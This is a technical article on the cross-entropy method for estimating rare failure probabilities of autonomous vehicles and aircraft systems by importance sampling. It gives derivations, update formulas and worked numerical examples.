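# The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimating Rare Failure Probabilities in Autonomous Systems

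## Rare failures, and why ordinary simulation is too slow

The cross-entropy method estimates very small probabilities by computer simulation. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher at the Technion in Haifa, developed it in the late 1990s, and engineers have since used it to estimate how often automated cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems fail. It is a form of importance sampling, in which the analyst simulates altered conditions that make failures common, then weights the results to correct for the alteration. The analyst chooses these conditions using cross-entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

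Testing an unfinished autonomous vehicle in real traffic can be dangerous, and formal verification, which proves that a system is safe under every possible disturbance, often scales poorly to large systems. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review methods that instead treat the system as a black box, run it in a simulator and observe the outcome. Engineers often do this late in development, when failures are already extremely rare.

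### A car cuts in

Suppose a human driver pulls in front of an automated car on a motorway. Whether the two cars collide depends on several things outside the automated car's control: the size of the gap, the speed of the other car, how hard its driver then brakes, and the errors in the automated car's distance sensor. These random inputs are called disturbances. Some, such as the initial gap, take one value per run, while others, such as sensor noise, take a new value at every time step. We write x for the full list of disturbances in one run.

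The nominal distribution, p(x), is a model of how often each combination of disturbances, x, occurs in real operation. Engineers build it from recorded data or expert judgement. Given x, the simulator computes the positions and speeds of both cars, step by step, until the encounter ends. The complete run, with all its states and disturbances, is a trajectory. Corso and colleagues assume that the system and its environment stay fixed during testing, so all the randomness is in the disturbances and any property of a run is a function of x.

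One such property is the failure measure, S(x), a number that shows how close the run came to failure. For the cut-in, a natural choice is the negative of the smallest distance between the cars, so that a larger S means more danger. A run in which the cars' smallest distance was 4 metres scores −4, and a collision scores 0. A run counts as a failure if S reaches the failure threshold, γ. Setting γ = 0 counts collisions, and setting γ = −1 also counts every approach within a metre. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists this kind of miss distance among the common choices for cars and aircraft. Other failures need a measure that combines several quantities. A near mid-air collision, for example, requires two aircraft to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same time.

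The failure probability is the chance that a run drawn from the nominal distribution fails:

$$P = \Pr_{x \sim p}\left[S(x) \ge \gamma\right] = \int \mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, p(x)\, dx .$$

The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, P is a probability per cut-in, and converting it to a rate per kilometre would also require the frequency of cut-ins. P depends on S only through which runs fail, so two failure measures that classify the same runs as collisions give the same P, even if they grade the safe runs differently. Grading the safe runs helps a search by distinguishing near misses from uneventful runs.

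### Finding a failure is a different task

An engineer with such a simulator may only want an example of a failure, meaning any x for which S(x) ≥ γ. Corso and colleagues call this search falsification. It is useful for debugging and can uncover ways of failing that nobody had thought of. But in the cut-in scenario, the search might return a car that enters half a metre ahead at half the speed and brakes to a standstill. The simulated system really does fail in this example, but the example gives almost no information about how often the system will fail on the road.

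Most-likely-failure analysis partly fixes this. It searches for the failing x with the highest nominal density p(x), which steers it away from extremely unlikely events. But it still returns a single point, and the density at a point is not a probability. A system might have one fairly plausible failure that occurs only at a very exact combination of gap and speed, and a broad range of failures that are each less plausible. The broad range can contribute most of P, and the most likely failure may lie outside it.

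Estimating the failure probability means adding up the nominal probability of every failure. Corso and colleagues describe this as the task that matters for acceptance and certification, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats it separately from falsification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification algorithms are poorly suited to this task because they tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. When they find no failure, it is also unclear how sure one can be that the system is safe, which Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem.

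### The cost of counting failures

The obvious way to estimate P is plain Monte Carlo: draw N independent runs from the nominal distribution and report the fraction that fail,

$$\hat P_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{S(x_i) \ge \gamma\} .$$

Each indicator equals 1 with probability P, so its mean is P and its variance is P(1 − P). Averaging N independent indicators leaves the mean at P, which makes the estimate unbiased, and divides the variance by N. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore

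$$\frac{\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}}{P} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}} .$$

The product NP is the expected number of failures among the N runs. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, and 1 percent requires about 10,000. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, gives the example of a one-in-a-million probability, for which a relative error of 1 percent requires 10¹⁰ runs. At one second per run, that would take about 317 years. A thousand processors would finish in roughly four months, but a change to the car's software would mean repeating all the runs.

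With too few simulation runs, the estimated failure probability can be zero simply because no failures occurred. If the true probability is one in a million, there is about a 37 percent chance of this happening in a million runs.

Kroese and colleagues show the effect on a model of a project with ten activities of random length, where the rare event is a total duration of at least 20 against an average of 1 for each activity. A million plain Monte Carlo runs gave an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which means that three runs reached the threshold. They put the relative error at 60 percent, close to 1/√3, and call the estimate "of little use". Importance sampling with the same number of runs gave 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 2 percent. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, needed 10⁸ plain runs to bring the error down to 3 percent for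 an event with a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, again in line with the formula. (Their figure for 10⁷ runs, 16.5 percent, is about twice what the formula gives and may be a slip.)

An advantage of plain Monte Carlo is that its relative error depends only on N and P, not on the number of disturbances in a run. Importance sampling can be faster, but it doesn't have this guarantee.

### Sampling from the wrong distribution on purpose

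Importance sampling draws its runs from a different distribution, the proposal q(x), under which failures are more common. For the cut-in, q might favour small gaps and hard braking. Counting failures under q would grossly overstate the danger, so each failing run has to count for less than one. The correct amount follows from multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral for P:

$$P = \int \mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, w(x)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

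The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If a certain combination of gap and braking is a thousand times more common under the proposal than in real traffic, a failing run with that combination counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the average of these weighted counts over N runs drawn from q:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{S(x_i) \ge \gamma\}\, w(x_i) .$$

By the line above, every term has mean P under q, so their average also has mean P. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of runs, as long as the proposal has density wherever a failing run has nominal density. De Boer and colleagues write this condition as q(x) = 0 ⇒ **1**{S(x) ≥ γ} p(x) = 0. The proposal can have zero density on safe runs, since they contribute nothing to P. If it has no density on some of the failures, the estimate converges to the probability of the remaining ones, which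 is too low, and the error can't be detected from the sampled runs.

A simplified version of the cut-in shows how much changing the sampling distribution can help. Suppose the outcome depends on a single disturbance, the delay before the sensors register the new car. The delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds, and the cars collide whenever it reaches 1.38 seconds. The failure probability is then e^(−13.8), almost exactly one in a million. If the delays are instead drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.48 seconds, the average delay among failures under the nominal distribution, about 39 percent of runs end in a collision. A run with a delay of exactly 1.38 seconds has a weight of about 0.000038, because such delays are about 26,000 times more common under the proposal than under the nominal distribution.

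Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002), in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*, derive the error for exponential disturbances in closed form. With one disturbance of nominal mean u and proposal mean v, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{v^2 e^{\gamma/v}}{u(2v-u)} - 1\right] .$$

For the sensor delay, the bracketed expression is about 18.5, so a relative error of 1 percent requires about 185,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹⁰, more than 50,000 times as many.

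In the same formula, the bracket grows without limit as v falls towards u/2, and the variance is infinite for any proposal mean of 0.05 seconds or less. Such a proposal still has density at every possible delay, so it meets the condition and the estimate is unbiased, but the estimate is worthless because the proposal makes long delays even rarer than they are in traffic. Unbiasedness describes the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and an engineer usually runs it only once. Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, note that substitutes for direct sampling generally have a larger variance than plain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling can have a smaller variance when the proposal is close enough to the best possible one.

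### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal, in the sense of the smallest variance, has a simple form. The variance of the importance sampling estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, w(x)^2\right] - P^2\right) .$$

The expectation inside the brackets is the mean square of a quantity whose mean is P. A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, and the two are equal only when the quantity never varies. The variance is therefore zero exactly when **1**{S(x) ≥ γ} w(x) takes the same value on every run the proposal can produce. That value has to be P, since P is its mean. So every run must fail, and every run must have p(x)/q(x) = P. Solving for q gives the ideal proposal:

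$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, p(x)}{P} .$$

This is the nominal distribution restricted to failures and scaled up so that it integrates to 1. In the sensor example, it is the exponential curve with everything below 1.38 seconds removed and the remainder multiplied by about a million. In the full cut-in, it is the distribution of collisions, with each kind as common relative to the others as under the nominal distribution. De Boer and colleagues point out that a single run from q* would be enough, because its weight equals the failure probability.

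But computing a weight under q* requires the value of q*(x), which has the unknown probability P in its denominator. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein name this as the main obstacle to using the ideal proposal, and *A study on the cross-entropy method for rare-event probability estimation* (2007) calls this proposal "ideal (but unattainable)" in its abstract.

One can draw runs from q* without knowing P. One way is to run plain Monte Carlo and keep only the failures, which takes about a million runs for each failure when P is one in a million. Kroese and colleagues describe a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that takes less computation, moving from one failing run to another by small random changes. Neither method provides the missing constant, so the weights still can't be used to estimate P from a sample of q*.

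The analyst can still compute q*(x) up to the unknown constant. For any x, one simulation shows whether the run fails. If it does, q*(x) is proportional to p(x), which the nominal model gives; otherwise, q*(x) is zero. The analyst can therefore look for a substitute by choosing a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and whose densities are easy to compute, such as exponential distributions with adjustable means, and picking the member closest to q*.

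### Where the method came from

The cross-entropy method grew out of a change in how to define the "closest" proposal. In two 1997 papers, one written alone and one with Lieber and Elmakis, Rubinstein proposed an algorithm for rare events that adjusted the proposal to minimise the estimated variance of the result. This is the most direct criterion, since the analyst wants to reduce variance. But it usually requires numerical optimisation, which *Estimating Buffer Overflows in Three Stages Using Cross-Entropy* (de Boer, Kroese and Rubinstein, 2002) describes as potentially time-consuming. The problem is also generally nonconvex, so a search can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

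Lieber and Rubinstein in 1998, and Rubinstein again in 1999, minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q* and the proposal instead of the variance. This literature also calls that divergence the cross-entropy. For many common families of distributions, the proposal that minimizes it has an explicit formula. This proposal may not minimize the variance, although Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein argue that the two minimizers tend to coincide as the event becomes rarer.

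*The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (Rubinstein, 1999) presents the method as a way to find the best solution to a hard optimisation problem, which is now its better-known use. A randomly generated solution almost never matches the best possible score, so reaching that score is a rare event, and a proposal that makes the event common generates good solutions. The starting distribution is arbitrary in optimisation, so de Boer and colleagues leave out the importance weights, but estimating a failure probability requires them. Without the weights, the estimate in the sensor example would be 39 percent, the fraction of runs that fail under the proposal, for a system that fails once in a million cut-ins.

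## Fitting the proposal by weighted maximum likelihood

To pick the member of a family closest to the ideal proposal, the analyst needs a measure of closeness. Write q(x; v) for the member with parameters v. In the sensor example, v is the mean delay. The cross-entropy method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(q^* \,\|\, q_v) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\left[\ln \frac{q^*(x)}{q(x; v)}\right] = \int q^*(x) \ln \frac{q^*(x)}{q(x; v)}\, dx ,$$

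which is the average, over failures, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For the sensor delay, with nominal mean u = 0.1 seconds and threshold γ = 1.38 seconds, the divergence for a proposal with mean v is ln(v/u) − 1 + (γ + u)/v. It is 13.8 for the nominal distribution (v = 0.1) and reaches its minimum of 2.7 at v = γ + u = 1.48 seconds, the proposal mean in the earlier example.

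These divergences determine roughly how many simulation runs are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions accurate estimation takes about e^D runs, where D is the divergence of the target from the proposal. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, apply this result with the ideal proposal as the target. For the sensor, e^13.8 is about a million, which is the number of plain Monte Carlo runs per failure, and e^2.7 is about 15. Estimates only start to become usable at around e^D runs, and a relative error of 1 percent takes far more.

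### From the divergence to a weighted fit

The divergence contains q*, which contains the unknown P, but P drops out of the minimisation. First, split the logarithm:

$$D(q^* \,\|\, q_v) = \int q^*(x) \ln q^*(x)\, dx - \int q^*(x) \ln q(x; v)\, dx .$$

The first integral does not depend on v, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second integral. Substituting the formula for q* gives

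$$\max_v \; \frac{1}{P} \int \mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, p(x) \ln q(x; v)\, dx .$$

The factor 1/P multiplies every candidate's score by the same positive number, so removing it leaves the best v unchanged. What remains is an average over the nominal distribution:

$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\} \ln q(x; v)\right] .$$

Runs from the nominal distribution almost never fail, so the analyst samples from some other distribution q₀ and corrects with the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q₀(x), exactly as when estimating P:

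$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{q_0}\left[\mathbf{1}\{S(x) \ge \gamma\}\, w(x) \ln q(x; v)\right] .$$

Finally, an average over N simulated runs replaces the expectation. Safe runs contribute nothing. With F for the set of failed runs and wᵢ for the weight of run i, the fitted parameters are

$$\hat v = \arg\max_v \sum_{i \in F} w_i \ln q(x_i; v) .$$

If all the weights were 1, this would be ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Here the data are the failed runs, and the weights correct for sampling under q₀, so the fit describes failures as they would occur in real operation. If no run fails, the sum is empty and there is nothing to fit. The cross-entropy method avoids this by starting with temporary failure thresholds that are easier to reach.

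The name "cross-entropy" comes from the second integral in the split. In information theory, −∫ q* ln q_v dx is the cross-entropy of the two distributions, and −∫ q* ln q* dx is the entropy of q*. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, which does not depend on v, so the same v minimises both the divergence and the cross-entropy. Some authors call both quantities the cross-entropy, but *Adaptive importance sampling via minimization of estimators* (Badowski, 2015) distinguishes between them.

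### The direction of the divergence

Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. D(q*‖q_v) is the average of log(q*/q_v) over failures drawn from q*. It rises when the proposal q_v gives little density to failures that are likely under q*, and it is infinite when q_v gives them none. Neglecting likely failures is the right error to penalise, because missed failures make the estimate too low without warning.

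The reverse divergence, D(q_v‖q*), averages over runs from the proposal. It is infinite if the proposal can generate any safe run, because q* is zero there. It would therefore be infinite for every exponential or Gaussian proposal for the sensor delay and could not be used to rank them. Among proposals that generate only failures, it can be small even when a proposal leaves some failures out. Suppose there are two equally likely failure modes, or ways of failing, and a proposal reproduces one perfectly but never generates the other. The reverse divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.7, although the resulting estimate would be half the true probability. The forward divergence, D(q*‖q_v), which the cross-entropy method uses, is infinite for this proposal.

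### Update formulas

For many standard distributions the weighted fit has an explicit solution. Most of them are exponential families, whose densities have the form

$$q(x; \eta) = h(x) \exp\left(\eta^{\top} t(x) - A(\eta)\right) .$$

Here t(x) is the sufficient statistic, a short list of quantities computed from x that carries all the information the data hold about the parameters. A(η) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and its gradient equals the mean of t(x) under the proposal. Setting the gradient of the weighted log-likelihood to zero therefore gives, as Kroese and colleagues show,

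$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\eta}\left[t(x)\right] = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} w_i\, t(x_i)}{\sum_{i \in F} w_i} .$$

The fitted proposal is the one under which the mean of t(x) equals the weighted average of t(x) over the failed runs. The second derivative of the objective is a negative multiple of the covariance of t(x), so there is only one maximum.

For a Gaussian disturbance, the statistics are x and x², and the update is the weighted mean and variance:

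$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} w_i x_i}{\sum_{i \in F} w_i}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} w_i (x_i - \hat\mu)^2}{\sum_{i \in F} w_i} .$$

An exponential disturbance has only a mean to fit, and its update is the same as the one for μ. For a disturbance with a few discrete values, such as the type of the other vehicle, the new probability of value k is the weighted share of failed runs in which it occurred:

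$$\hat v_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} w_i \mathbf{1}\{x_i = k\}}{\sum_{i \in F} w_i} .$$

If no failed run in the sample includes value k, this formula sets the probability of k to zero, so later rounds can't generate it.

The fit depends on the failures only through these averages. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) gives a justification: among proposals of any form, the fitted one minimises the worst-case divergence over all targets that share the measured average of t(x). But a Gaussian fitted to two separate groups of failures can easily have its mean in the safe region between them.

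### A refit by hand

Suppose the cut-in has two disturbances, the error of the distance sensor in metres and whether the other driver brakes hard. Under the nominal distribution, the sensor error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and 10 percent of drivers brake hard. The current proposal shifts the mean error to 2 and makes half of the drivers brake hard. A sensor error x then contributes a factor of e^(2−2x) to the weight. Hard braking contributes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and gentle braking 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Five of the simulated runs end in a collision:

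| Run | Sensor error (m) | Braking | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | hard | 0.0271 | 32% |
| 2 | 2.5 | hard | 0.0100 | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0 | gentle | 0.0330 | 38% |
| 4 | 3.0 | hard | 0.0037 | 4% |
| 5 | 3.5 | gentle | 0.0121 | 14% |

The weights add up to 0.0858. Dividing the weighted sum of the errors by this total gives a new mean of 2.70 metres. The weighted variance is 0.29. Runs 1, 2 and 4 carry 47 percent of the total weight, so the new probability of hard braking is 47 percent.

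Without the weights, the mean would be 2.8 metres and the probability of hard braking would be 60 percent. That probability is too high because the current proposal made hard braking five times as common as it is on the road. Runs 3 and 4 have the same sensor error, but run 3 has nine times the weight. Five failures are far too few for a real fit, since runs 1 and 3 carry 70 percent of the weight.

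### Minimising the variance instead

Rubinstein's original criterion was the variance of the estimate. Substituting q* into the variance formula gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbb{E}_{q^*}\left[\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x; v)}\right] - 1\right) .$$

The expression in the large brackets is the chi-square divergence. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) describes the two criteria as different measures of distance from the same ideal proposal. The variance depends on the average of the ratio q*/q_v over failures, while the cross-entropy method uses the average of its logarithm. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so a small variance guarantees a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence does not guarantee a small variance, because a few failures with an enormous ratio can dominate the variance and barely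 affect the average logarithm.

The logarithm also makes the cross-entropy fit easy. When the disturbances are independent under the proposal, q(x; v) is a product and ln q(x; v) is a sum with one term per disturbance. Each term has its own parameters, so the analyst can fit a hundred disturbances one at a time. Minimizing the variance instead requires a numerical search over all the parameters at once, because the variance contains the product itself. Chan and Kroese, in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, give this separability as the reason the cross-entropy problem is typically much easier than variance minimization.

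Local minima are less of a difference than some descriptions suggest. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling via Stochastic Convex Programming*, Ryu and Boyd (2014) prove that for any exponential family, the variance is convex in the natural parameters, η in the formula above. For a Gaussian, these are its mean divided by its variance, and the inverse of its variance. *Efficient estimation of multiple expectations with the same sample* (2022) objects that the variance is not convex in the parameters, even for Gaussians, but switching from the natural parameters to another set can't create new local minima. For these families, a search that reaches a minimum has therefore found the best proposal, though it takes more computation than a formula.

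In the sensor example, the two criteria nearly agree. A mean delay of 1.43 seconds minimizes the variance, while cross-entropy chooses 1.48 seconds, and the variances at these two values differ by less than 0.1 percent. *A Comparison of Cross-Entropy and Variance Minimization Strategies* (Chan, Glynn and Kroese, 2011) proves that the criteria agree in the limit for three related problems. In each, a run fails if the sum of n independent random quantities exceeds γ, and the proposal has one adjustable parameter. For exponential quantities with a nominal mean of 1, both criteria choose a mean that approaches γ/n as γ grows. The criteria also agree in the limit for Pareto and Weibull quantities, which take extreme values much more often than exponential ones. The paper leaves open whether the agreement is general.

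Chan and Kroese compared the criteria on a larger problem, the probability that many loans in a portfolio default together. The model has hundreds of random variables, but the proposal family has only five parameters, so minimising the variance was feasible and took about two seconds. The cross-entropy fit was instant. For probabilities from about 8 × 10⁻³ down to 4 × 10⁻⁸, the relative errors with 50,000 runs were 0.5 to 1.8 percent for cross-entropy and 0.5 to 1.7 percent for minimum variance.

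The agreement depends on the family, however, and can fail badly. Suppose a single Gaussian sensor error with mean 0 and variance 1 causes a collision whenever it reaches 3. If the proposal is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean, cross-entropy gives a mean of 3.28, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 220 times as many runs. If the variance is adjustable too, cross-entropy matches the narrow spread of the failures and gives a variance of 0.07. The divergence falls, but the variance of the estimate becomes infinite, as it would here with any Gaussian proposal that has less than half the nominal variance. (The refit by hand, with a variance of 0.29, has the same defect if arbitrarily large sensor errors cause collisions.) Most estimates would still be close to the truth, because the infinite variance comes from extremely rare runs with huge weights. Holding the proposal's variance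 at its nominal value avoids the problem.

In the other calculation, a sideways gust has the same Gaussian distribution, and the car leaves its lane if the gust reaches 3 to the right or 3.5 to the left. The average failing gust is 2.25 to the right, so with the variance fixed at 1, cross-entropy gives a mean of 2.25. Leftward failures then occur about once in 200 million runs. For these failures the ratio q*/q_v is more than 20 million, but cross-entropy uses its logarithm, which is only about 17, and the good fit on the right outweighs this. The variance of the estimate is about 10,000 times that of plain Monte Carlo. An engineer would most likely see only rightward failures and report a probability 15 percent too low. Choosing the mean to minimise the variance of the estimate gives about 0.2, which is safe but needs only about a quarter fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo. It is better to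 widen the family by letting the proposal's variance change too. Cross-entropy then gives a variance of 6.3, and the estimate needs about a fiftieth of the runs that plain Monte Carlo does.

Cross-entropy's performance varies across published experiments. Li and colleagues found that a Gaussian sampler fitted by cross-entropy kept its relative error roughly constant as the event became rarer, down to a probability of 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. But the sampler occasionally produced much larger errors, so they plotted the median of 20 repetitions. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* reports similar results from both criteria, with cross-entropy slightly more stable. In Badowski's simulations of a randomly moving particle, cross-entropy gave the highest variances of the criteria compared.

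Part of the difference can come from noise in the fit, because the best parameters are only estimated. Badowski proves that when the family contains a proposal with zero variance, that proposal is optimal under both criteria, but under suitable assumptions the cross-entropy estimates scatter around it with four times the covariance of the other criterion's estimates. How much a fitting error matters depends on the problem. For sums of exponential quantities, Chan and colleagues find that a fixed error in the proposal mean has a negligible effect once γ is large. For Pareto quantities, the squared relative error grows only as a power of ln γ at the best parameter, but roughly as γ^h if the parameter is too large by a fixed amount h.

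### When there is no formula

Some exponential families have no explicit update. A fitted gamma distribution, for example, must match the weighted averages of both x and ln x, and no elementary formula solves these two equations for its parameters. The weighted log-likelihood is still concave in the natural parameters, so standard convex optimisation finds the maximum. Chan and Kroese suggest Newton's method for this case, although in their own experiments they matched the mean and variance, which is faster but only approximate.

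For more flexible proposals, such as mixtures of several distributions or neural networks, the objective can have many local maxima. The usual approach is to improve the parameters in small steps along the gradient,

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha \sum_{i \in F} w_i \nabla_v \ln q(x_i; v) ,$$

where α is the step size. The gradient involves only the proposal's density, so the simulator can remain a black box, and the analyst can reuse the same failed runs for many steps.

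Ryu and Boyd instead minimise the variance with gradient steps, updating the proposal after every run and averaging the weighted results. They prove that the variance of this estimate approaches the lowest that the proposal family allows. But the gradient from a safe run is zero, so the proposal does not change until the first failure. In their example of estimating the area of a quadrilateral that covers 16 percent of a unit square, the first sample to land inside the quadrilateral came on run 33. If the proposal started at the nominal distribution and the failure probability were one in a million, the first update would take about a million runs.

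## Elite samples and the moving threshold

The weighted fit needs failed runs, but a sample from the nominal distribution almost never contains any when failures are rare. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) call this the "cold start" problem in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. The cross-entropy method solves it by temporarily treating the most dangerous runs in a nominal sample as failures. It fits a proposal to these runs and samples from it. The new runs are generally more dangerous, so the method uses the most dangerous of them to set a stricter threshold. It repeats these steps until it reaches the real failure threshold.

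The elite samples are the runs used in place of failures. The elite fraction, ρ, is their share of the runs, typically 1 to 10 percent. The intermediate level, γₜ, is the lowest score among the elite samples, where t is the round number.

### The algorithm

The analyst chooses a family of proposals that contains the nominal distribution, an elite fraction ρ, the number of runs N in each round, and the number of runs N₁ for the final estimate. The method then goes as follows.

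1. Start with the nominal distribution as the proposal, so that q(x; v₀) = p(x), and set t = 1.
2. Draw N runs from q(x; vₜ₋₁). For each run, compute the failure measure S(xᵢ) and the weight wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ; vₜ₋₁).
3. Rank the runs by S and set γₜ to the lowest score among the top ρN. This is the (1 − ρ) quantile of the sample.
4. If γₜ is above γ, lower it to γ.
5. Refit the proposal to the runs that reach the level, using the weights:

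$$v_t = \arg\max_v \sum_{i:\, S(x_i) \ge \gamma_t} w_i \ln q(x_i; v) .$$

6. If γₜ is still below γ, add 1 to t and return to step 2.
7. Otherwise, draw N₁ new runs from the last proposal and estimate P by importance sampling.

Step 4 keeps the method from targeting an event rarer than failure. In the last round, the refit uses every failing run, even if far more than a fraction ρ of the runs fail.

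Step 3 requires a failure measure S that takes different values for different safe runs. If S were 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, every run in a collision-free sample would score 0, so all of them would count as elite and the refit would return roughly the nominal distribution. How easy it is to estimate a given failure probability therefore depends on how S ranks the near misses.

### A Gaussian example, worked exactly

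Suppose a run fails when a single Gaussian disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1 reaches 4. Then S(x) = x, γ = 4, and the failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The proposals are Gaussians with variance 1 and an adjustable mean m, and ρ is 0.1.

With an unlimited number of runs per round, both the level and the refit have exact formulas. A tenth of the runs from a proposal with mean m exceed m + 1.28, so that is the next level unless it is above 4. The weights correct for the current proposal, so the refit gives the average of the nominal distribution beyond the level:

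$$m_t = \frac{\varphi(\gamma_t)}{1 - \Phi(\gamma_t)} ,$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Top 10% begins at | Level used | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4.60 | 4 | 4.23 |
| Final sample | 4.23 | 59% | | | |

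Under the nominal distribution, 10 percent of runs reach the first level and 0.12 percent reach the second. Reaching the second level is therefore more than 80 times rarer under that distribution, although a tenth of the runs in the second round reach it.

For a proposal with mean m, the squared relative error of the final estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\left[\frac{e^{m^2}\left(1 - \Phi(\gamma + m)\right)}{P^2} - 1\right] .$$

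At m = 4.23 the bracketed term is about 4.5, so reaching a relative error of 1 percent takes about 45,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 316 million, 7,000 times as many. With N = 1,000 runs per round, the three rounds of refitting add only 3,000 runs, though the levels and means would vary a little around the values in the table.

Fitting the variance as well as the mean makes the levels rise more slowly. The runs beyond a high level are tightly bunched, so the refitted Gaussian is narrow, and the top tenth of its runs lie only slightly further out. The levels become 1.28, 2.28, 3.03, 3.65 and 4, taking five rounds instead of three. For distant thresholds, doubling γ roughly doubles the number of rounds when the variance is fixed and roughly quadruples it when the variance is fitted. Such narrow Gaussians can also give the final estimate infinite variance.

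### A network of ten activities

The project with ten activities of random length shows how the method works with several parameters. Five paths lead from start to end, and the project lasts as long as the longest path. The durations are independent and exponential, each with a nominal mean of 1, and the proposal can change each mean separately. Failure is again a total duration of at least 20. Kroese and colleagues used 100,000 runs per round and ρ = 0.1. The levels were 7.05, 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and 20. A final sample of a million runs gave the estimate of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶. Its relative error was 2 percent, compared with 60 percent for plain Monte Carlo.

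The fitted means show which activities matter. Four of the paths have three activities and one has two. The activity that is only on the two-activity path ended with a mean of 1.2, close to its nominal value. The three activities shared by several paths ended with means of 3.7 to 4.0, and the others with means of 2.2 to 2.9.

Even so, the mean durations along each three-activity path add up to only about 9 to 10, far short of 20. A project that takes this long usually has one extremely long path, on which each activity averages about 7. The refit averages over projects with different long paths, so it raises the means of many activities moderately instead of raising a few a lot, which is why the gain is smaller than in the Gaussian example. A relative error of 1 percent would take about 4 million runs, compared with about 5.8 billion for plain Monte Carlo.

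In a smaller example, de Boer and colleagues used five rounds of 1,000 runs and a final sample of 100,000 to estimate a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which had taken 10⁸ runs with plain Monte Carlo. The estimate was 1.34 × 10⁻⁵, with the same relative error of 3 percent. The rounds took less than half a second and the final sample took 3 seconds, compared with about 6,350 seconds for plain Monte Carlo.

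### Choosing the elite fraction and the sample size

A smaller elite fraction raises the level faster but leaves fewer runs for the fit. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, only ten runs determine the new proposal. Keeping 100 elite samples at that fraction takes 10,000 runs per round. The Gaussian example would then need two rounds and 20,000 runs, compared with three rounds and 3,000 runs at ρ = 0.1.

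At ρ = 0.5, the same example takes twelve rounds of 200 runs. The total of 2,400 is slightly lower, but the rounds have to run one after another, which wastes time when many processors are available. A large elite fraction can also stop the level from ever reaching γ.

Kroese and colleagues recommend values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.1. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) usually chose values from 0.01 to 0.2 for a highway driving simulator.

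Each round can usually use far fewer samples than the final estimate. Kroese and colleagues give 1,000 and 100,000 as an example. A moderate error in the proposal makes the final estimate less efficient but leaves it unbiased, so the refits can be less precise than the estimate. Weighting reduces the information in each round, so 100 elite samples in the second round of the Gaussian example are worth about 80 equally weighted ones.

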